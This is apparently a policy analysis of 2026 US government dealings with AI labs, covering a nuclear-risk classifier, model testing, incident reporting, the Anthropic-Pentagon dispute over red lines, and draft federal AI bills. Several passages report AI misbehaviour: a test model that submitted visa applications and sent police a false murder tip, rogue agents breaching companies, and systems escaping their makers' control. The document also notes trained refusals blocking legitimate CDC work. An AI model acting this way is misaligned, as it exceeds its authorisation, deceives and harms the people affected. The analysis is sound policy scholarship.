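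Turning the tests into a filter was awkward because each side held information it could not share. The NNSA knew which questions suggest that someone is designing a weapon, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic had real conversations, which it had promised to keep private. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes their workaround. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The company then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples, ran the classifier on them and sent the scores to the agency, which checked them against the right answers. The two sides repeated this until the results improved.

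In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas in real use almost none are. A test of a few hundred prompts is also too small to detect a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, if ten conversations in a million were dangerous, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about a thousand harmless ones.

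When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, it produced false alarms. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is mildly encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming.

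The NNSA gained a way to detect warning signs of nuclear weapons work in a product it does not own, and Anthropic gained knowledge it could not have obtained alone. Anthropic also offered the method to other developers through an industry body. The drawback is that the public cannot inspect the list of warning signs. Few people will mind the government keeping such a list secret for nuclear weapons, but the same method would work just as well with a list of political subjects, so it matters who is allowed to add to it.

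### Cleared staff and secondments

A company without security-cleared staff may hear an agency's conclusions but not the reasons for them. Cleared staff can hear the reasons and correct officials who misunderstand how a model works. But they cannot later explain their worries about a model to uncleared colleagues or the public.

In a secondment, one organisation lends another a member of staff for a fixed period, which shares expertise without anyone changing employer. The prominent American cases have instead been outright hires. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, became the centre's head of AI safety. In Britain, people have also moved from intelligence to AI safety. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director.

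American agencies need outside help. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three bodies responsible for setting up the classified benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Short staffing makes an outside expert more valuable to an agency, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice if the expert's advice favored a former employer.

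Having worked at an AI lab can also become a political problem. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, then replaced him with Fall while Burns was still settling in. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because it disliked Anthropic.

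### Reporting incidents

In late September 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had been misusing outside systems. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

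The Super Intelligence Force responded with a statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The Force told every AI company to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, and called this "not optional". It cited no statute and named no penalty, so compliance depends on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

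Incident reports help agencies protect their own systems and give safety researchers a record of what models do outside experiments, which tests cannot provide. The task force also told Anthropic to be open with the public, which helps researchers more than the classified benchmark does. But reporting can hurt the company that does it. Anthropic reported incidents involving its own models and received a public rebuke that used the word "fraudulent". If reporting brings companies more trouble than staying quiet, they will learn not to look very hard for incidents. The task force partly allowed for this by directing its threats at late reports and poor repairs, but it has not promised gentler treatment to companies that report promptly.

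### What the Mythos warning changed

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is the best evidence that a laboratory's warning can change policy. When the company announced the model in April, it said Mythos was too dangerous for general release. It gave access to a limited group of companies and other organisations so they could look for security holes.

The announcement alarmed the intelligence agencies and the cybersecurity industry, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also worried about the financial system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which was then in a fight with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). These accounts give more detail about who was alarmed than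 about whom Anthropic briefed in private.

The government moved quickly after that. By the end of April, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The three new testing agreements followed on 5 May, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change from the earlier approach of innovation without guardrails. Officials disagreed on how far to go. According to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), one compared the plan to the approval of new drugs, and others hurried to play this down. Trump dropped a draft order in May and signed a milder one in June. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) traces the dropped draft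 partly to Mythos.

Within about two months, an administration that had dismissed AI safety was asking to see models before release. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the warning and how much to the model itself, because outsiders could try the model and see that Anthropic was giving up sales by holding it back. The warning did let officials react before a criminal had a similar tool, which is probably its main achievement.

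In the second week of June, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra guardrails. Within days, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took the company's models offline. Amazon had raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Bessent, whose own worries had led to Anthropic's contacts with the administration in April. But Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. Anthropic's spring contacts did not prevent the shutdown, but they may well have shortened it.

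### Choosing what to tell officials

Anyone who warns a government that AI is dangerous also tells it that AI is powerful. For hacking, the two messages are nearly the same, because a model that can break into any bank can also break into a foreign ministry. In a single week of June, the government set out both to review the most advanced models and to use them.

Loss of control differs from other dangers because an army has little use for a system that ignores its orders. Evidence that models disobey therefore gives officials a reason to be careful and little reason to want such a system. It can still draw attention to capability, because people fear a disobedient system only if they also believe it is capable. The events of 2026 give some support to the idea that the kind of warning governments receive affects how they respond. Warnings about hacking led to a classified benchmark of hacking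 ability. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked for the September accord, which covers alignment. But the August framework still tested hacking, even though rogue agents had breached companies weeks earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

Some researchers would rather say nothing because they fear starting a race. That made more sense before Mythos. Officials now know that the technology matters, and if researchers stay quiet, officials will mostly hear about it from someone else. Researchers can still choose what to emphasise. "Whoever builds it first wins" is an argument for a crash programme, while "nobody yet knows how to control it" is an argument for tests and for the power to stop. Researchers who think a government project would be safer than several companies have reason to use both arguments. Those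 who fear such a project should keep to the evidence about control and attach a specific request, so that officials do not have to invent their own response.

The audience also matters. Bessent took up Mythos because he was responsible for the banks. A former Commerce official said in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that the administration was "allergic" to the word "safety". People who wanted to be heard therefore talked about national security instead. This got them a hearing, but it also affected what the government later tested.

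### Secrecy and a narrower idea of safety

The order to stop publishing came while officials were worrying that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the pause was to last while the administration put the June order into effect. One real argument for the pause is that a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could show others how to do it. But that argument applies to methods, not to the fact that a model failed a test. AISI tells the public a fair amount about its tests without revealing such methods.

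Republican senator Ted Budd objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let the centre publish its findings where possible, because this helps other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also noted that under the June order the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A laboratory could therefore hand over its model and never learn what the testers found.

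The secrecy also covers the rules for testing. In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records about the testing framework. In November the White House cyber office still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The classified benchmark covers hacking but not alignment, so researchers who join that work also risk spending their time on a smaller problem than the one they came to work on. A safety team that wants alignment tests included should ask for them while negotiating the agreement, when it still has something to offer.

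### Dependence on one administration

The Commerce secretary sets CAISSI's duties by instruction, so a later secretary can change them. In May 2026 the department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation. A bill that a House committee took up in June, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but companies could still ignore it.

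The nuclear filter shows that even a successful partnership is vulnerable. In February 2026, during the fight over military use, Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company. Nobody had complained about the filter, but it was at risk because a different department had fallen out with Anthropic. Work that several developers share is less vulnerable to such disputes, which is a good practical reason to pass the method on.

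Relations that depend on one official are weaker still. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. A laboratory that had spent the spring getting to know Fall had to start again with his replacement.

### Whom CAISSI answers to

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. That story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former government officials. The October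 report cited a White House official, so the two accounts come from both current and former officials, and the basic fact looks fairly secure.

Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Supporters reply that a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. They have a point, because the centre's main problem in June was a lack of influence, and the chief technology officer of Britain's AISI also advises the prime minister. But AISI can still publish, whereas Cairncross was one of the officials who told the American centre to stop publishing. An informal arrangement is also harder to check than a formal transfer, because no document specifies who may change a finding.

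### Telling influence from capture

Safety researchers have influence when their evidence leads an agency to do something it would not otherwise have done. Either side can be captured. A company may get an agency to treat it leniently, or researchers may soften what they say to keep an agency's favour. Influence and both kinds of capture look alike to outsiders, who see only friendly meetings.

Unwelcome findings are probably the best evidence of independence. Before June the centre published reports on security flaws in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, but these are weak evidence because they suited both the US government and American companies. A critical report on an American model, released against its developer's wishes, would be much stronger evidence.

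It also matters whether the same people write a standard and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order because the NSA's director helps set the threshold for covered models and then decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, and that officials publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres take no money from AI developers, which protects them from capture by the companies. But they depend on Defense Department contracts, so they would be a less convincing check on the government.

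It also matters whether officials treat companies alike. If they rebuked Anthropic publicly but handle the next developer's incident report with a private phone call, the reporting rule is being applied according to which companies they favour. Personnel decisions matter for the same reason. When an agency drops a director over a former employer, its remaining staff learn which views are safe.

The six companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan, but nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. Outsiders will be able to see whom the companies choose, and whether those auditors may publish without permission. (Some developers already have private evaluators working inside them.)

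Silence is the hardest sign to interpret, because captured and careful agencies both say very little. To reduce the doubt, developers signing a testing agreement could ask for the right to publish each test's date, its general subject, and whether the result changed the model or its release. This information would not help an attacker. If publication stopped, or if test after test changed nothing, outsiders would have a reason to ask why.

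## Keeping limits on use when the government is the customer

When a government agency buys a model rather than just testing it, the agency decides how to use it, and the developer has a say only through the limits it attaches to the sale. Developers call the uses they commit never to allow "red lines". In 2026 Anthropic fought the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over two of its red lines. The dispute is the most direct test so far of whether a company's red lines survive government pressure.

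### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's rules for the department. They were looser than its rules for commercial customers, and permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks targets and kills without a human decision.

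For about two years the government did not treat these limits as a danger. The department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

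The company had a different reason for each. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, given what a mistake could do. On surveillance, it thought AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about people's movements and purchases but never have had enough analysts to read them all, and with AI it would not need them. As models improve, the objection to autonomous weapons may therefore stop applying, while the objection to surveillance gets stronger.

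### The ultimatum

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had plenty of other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording.

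If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that it is too valuable to do without.

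Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said he could not "in good conscience" agree to its terms. He had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

More than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Agencies complied within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built the nuclear filter with Anthropic, sent the company stop-work orders.

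A few hours after the designation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, Hegseth and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI to take Anthropic's place. But on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the department and Anthropic were "very close" to a deal.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

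Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, but it matters more for a government takeover because an order under the act would have kept Anthropic working for the military on the military's terms. Before the deadline passed, Rozenshtein (2026) analysed the threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. He is a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but his analysis concedes a good deal to the government.

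The act's main compulsory section grants two powers. The priorities power, which officials regularly use to have government orders filled first, would only have given the Pentagon the same Claude sooner. The broader power lets the president force companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. Governments have barely used the allocation part since the Korean War, so nobody knows how much courts would allow under it.

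Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on whether the government demands an existing product or a new one. If it demanded the current Claude without the contractual limits, the government would argue that this is the same model under different terms of sale. Anthropic would reply that it sells Claude without limits to nobody, so this would be a new product. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive, but thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

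The government would find it harder to defend forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer resisted certain uses. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and under the act's regulations a company can normally refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government could answer that the act defines services to include developing critical technology. But courts are wary of agencies that claim vast powers from vague statutes, and a judge in a similar case refused to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone. Anthropic could also argue that training is expression, which would make forced retraining compelled speech, though that question is unsettled.

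The government can therefore use the act against a limit written into a contract more easily than against one trained into a model, and Anthropic had written its two limits into a contract.

A company would risk criminal penalties by ignoring an order, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Getting a suspension can take days, and the military would have the unrestricted model in the meantime. Rozenshtein also points out that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone changed companies' behaviour. The threat did not work on Anthropic, although other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. When Hegseth made the threat, the act was due to expire in September 2026, so any use after that depends on Congress having renewed it.

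### Two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. As the law firm Jones Walker explained, a challenge under the older, narrower law, which covers military procurement, goes to an ordinary trial court. A challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March.

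On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the statute let officials brand an American company this way. Her injunction did not require the department to buy Claude or stop it from changing suppliers.

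The judges in Washington were less sympathetic, and on 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they reviewed it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than court interference in military supply "during an active military conflict".

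On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on almost all its claims. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and government lawyers did not dispute this. That left only a lack of trust, which Michael had blamed partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misapplied a law meant for covert saboteurs.

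A week later, on 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, and Lin had no authority over it, so the announcement did not defy Lin's ruling.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person, with or without a bad motive, might manipulate a product to deny its function. The definition, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said it has no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour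 through training in each new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old one "trapped in amber".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

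The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a major reason for the punishment, whereas the majority found that the company was excluded because it refused a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's finding, because he named both the term and the penalty before Amodei publicly refused. But the scale of the response supports Lin's, because a department that merely distrusted a supplier would have no reason to forbid defence contractors to use Claude for unrelated work. The government's own lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this. The refusal probably led to the exclusion, and the public argument probably made the punishment harsher.

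Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

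In the meantime, the label affects much more than the Pentagon's purchases. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company estimates its lost business at billions of dollars.

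Anthropic never gave up its red lines, but they did not determine what the military could do with AI, because another supplier was available within hours. If only one of several companies holds a red line, it mostly determines which company gets the contract.

### Who should decide

The government's main argument is about democracy: voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. Trump wrote that the company wanted the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military something essential and then keeping control over lawful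 uses of it.

Officials could point to two episodes. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Still, calling a supplier during a military operation is a bad way to settle whether a use is allowed, and officers would understandably dislike it.

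The judges were also worried about unpredictability. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of every developer's models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

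The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that interferes with a particular mission, but weaker against one that states its limits before the sale and offers to help the customer leave. Hegseth said he had other suppliers, so Anthropic could not veto anything by refusing. At most, the argument shows that the department was free to stop buying Claude, which Lin also accepted. Contractors who build Claude into their own products are a harder issue, because ending a direct contract would not remove Claude from those products. The appeals court relied partly on this when it let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining each use.

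Requiring that uses be "lawful" also limits the government less than it seems to. The executive branch's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and for classified programmes they are often the only ones to do so for years. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. Even if he meant it, his assurance does not cover the surveillance Anthropic was worried about, which is legal because no legislator foresaw it.

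If elected officials should decide, Congress is the obvious body to write general rules. Rozenshtein argued this before the ultimatum. He thinks that if Congress had set rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military and Hegseth would not have needed the threat.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Accounts of OpenAI's contract differ because the company described its limits one way and the contract expresses them another way. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces OpenAI's three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two sound like Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI says other labs generally share them.

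The contract wording printed in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In *Perfectly Transparent*, the pseudonymous blogger drew337494 described this as "not-quite prohibiting" the use. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* includes the same condition in its summary of the red line on autonomous weapons.

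If the department's policy requires a human to approve a strike, OpenAI's system cannot approve it alone. If the department changes that policy, the same contract would allow the system to approve the strike alone, provided no law or regulation forbids it. Anthropic's limit did not depend on the customer's policy.

The limits on surveillance are less clear. Critics attacked the original terms as vague, and Altman announced additions a few days later. The Intercept (2026) reported his claim that these would stop domestic spying, and that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Excluding the NSA is a real restriction, and it is easier to check than a ban on "mass surveillance" because it names who may not use the system. However, it does not cover surveillance by agencies outside the department. According to The Intercept,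 the company's changing explanations only raised more doubts.

OpenAI had a good argument about enforcement. It said that some competitors had weakened their technical safeguards for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It said its own models would run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operated, including classifiers that could check whether anyone crossed a red line. Anthropic had nothing comparable on Claude Gov, where a monitor gave prompts risk scores but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts.

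A classifier can only recognise what appears in the conversation. Whether a search of someone's messages is lawful may depend on a warrant that isn't included there. OpenAI could notice something alarming, ask about it, and be told that government lawyers had approved it. Running models only in the cloud keeps them off a drone's computer, though a targeting system could still use them over a network.

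OpenAI seems to have agreed to any lawful use, with some additional restrictions and better monitoring. Anthropic had firmer wording but almost no way to tell whether the department followed it.

### Four places to put a red line

A developer can write a red line into a contract or into its usage policy, the rules it sets for all or some of its customers. It can also train the model to refuse requests that cross the line, or ask legislators to put the limit into a statute. These methods overlap. For example, Anthropic's limits were in a usage policy, but they were binding only because the department's suppliers had agreed to that policy by contract.

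| Where the limit is | Who can remove it | How fast | Who would see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Both parties together; possibly the government alone, under the Defense Production Act | Days | The developer, if it can monitor use |
| Usage policy | The developer alone, unless a contract fixes the terms | As soon as it publishes new rules | The developer, if it can monitor use |
| Trained behaviour | Whoever can retrain the model | As long as retraining and testing take | The user sees a refusal; others may see nothing |
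| Statute | Congress and the president, or Congress overriding a veto | Usually months or years | Courts and inspectors, if they get access |

A usage policy is the easiest limit to change because the developer can loosen it without anyone else's consent. This helps the developer correct mistakes, but it also means officials who want a looser policy only have to persuade one company's management. Changing a contract at least requires a negotiation and leaves a record of who asked for what.

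Neither is much use if the developer cannot see how customers use the model, and the Maduro episode suggests that it cannot safely ask about it either. Michael's memo listed the executive's question to the contractor among the reasons to distrust Anthropic, and other suppliers will have noticed. A contractual right to regular information about use would avoid this problem, because an executive could get the information without raising a suspicion.

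Limits trained into a model apply even when the developer cannot monitor its use, so a model that reliably refuses a task will also refuse it on a classified network. But a model often cannot detect a task's purpose. For example, someone could divide mass surveillance into thousands of ordinary requests to summarise a document or match two names. Training can also block legitimate work, such as a public health agency's questions about dangerous diseases. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

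The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal risk to this method. If motive is irrelevant and shaping a model through training can count as manipulating it, a trained refusal may fit the court's definition of a supply-chain risk more closely than a contract clause does. Disclosing the refusal and getting the department's written agreement to it, as OpenAI apparently did with its safety systems, should reduce that risk but would not remove it, because the issue comes up again with each new version.

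A contract for "all lawful uses" excludes whatever the law forbids, so a statutory ban on a form of surveillance would immediately make OpenAI's clause a firm limit on it. The ban would also bind every supplier, so the department could not avoid it by switching to another. But Congress would have to pass it, and officials can interpret a statute narrowly in secret. Without a duty to report on use, a ban might be no easier to police than Anthropic's policy was.

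### After a takeover

If the government merges the companies into one project, the officials who direct it can withdraw a contract or usage policy by internal order. A contract needs two parties, and a usage policy needs someone outside the government to issue it, but the merger leaves no independent developer to fill either role. Promises that a company won from the government before the merger might guide the project's staff for a while, but nobody could enforce them unless the statute creating the project carried them over.

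Limits trained into the models would last longer. The project would inherit the models as the companies left them, and removing a refusal would take time and skilled people, who would know exactly what they were removing. That would give colleagues a chance to object and make secret removal harder. The project would still own the weights and employ the engineers, so training could delay a determined leadership but not stop it. The same is true of training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders.

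A statute limiting government use would help the most, and in one respect it would help more under a merged project than it would now. When several developers compete for contracts, the government can get around one developer's limit by going to another. With a merged project it would have no other developer to turn to, so a limit that held inside the project would cover all the most capable models in the country.

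Limits would be harder to enforce inside a merged project, however. The public knows about Michael's memo, his "very close" email and the lack of evidence for a kill switch because Anthropic was a separate company that could sue the government and had billions of dollars at stake. Lin's court could make officials produce their records, and more than a dozen groups, including employees of OpenAI and Google, filed briefs supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In a merged project, the developer and the customer would both answer to the president, and neither would sue the other. Enforcing a red line in the founding law would require giving someone else the right to see how the project uses its models and legal standing to sue when it breaks the law.

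## Pressing for public rules from outside the labs and agencies

Advocacy groups and academics can lobby for laws, sue, press officials to publish what they are doing, and try to change what voters want. Unlike Anthropic, they have no government contract to defend in court, and most have no security clearance or access to unreleased models. Their best chance comes early, because it is easier to write limits into a new power than to impose them on officials who are used to working without any.

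### Designs for a federal law

A law on frontier AI has to settle who evaluates the models, who can block one, what the public gets to see, and what happens to existing state laws.

The oldest of the main proposals is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced systems, and Hawley renewed his call for them when Trump signed an executive order for voluntary reviews in June. The department oversees nuclear weapons, so it already has people who can test dangerous things in secret. Winter and Bullock wrote in *Radical Optionality* in April 2026 that Washington treated the bill as a way to send a message, with no serious chance of passing.

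OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. It argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should decide the rules. Once the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, has enough expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before release, and developers would publish the findings and their response. But the centre could only recommend changes, and if it missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A centre as short of money as CAISI might miss the deadline often.

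In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more demanding bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report at least every six months and cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. It would judge whether, given the company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. This standard leaves a lot of room for argument, since a company that expects its model to cure cancer could justify a great deal of risk.

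If the commerce secretary finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. During that time courts can hear only constitutional objections. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

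### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill's thresholds of harm are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, and traces the wording to California law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend one.

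*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the objections to the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

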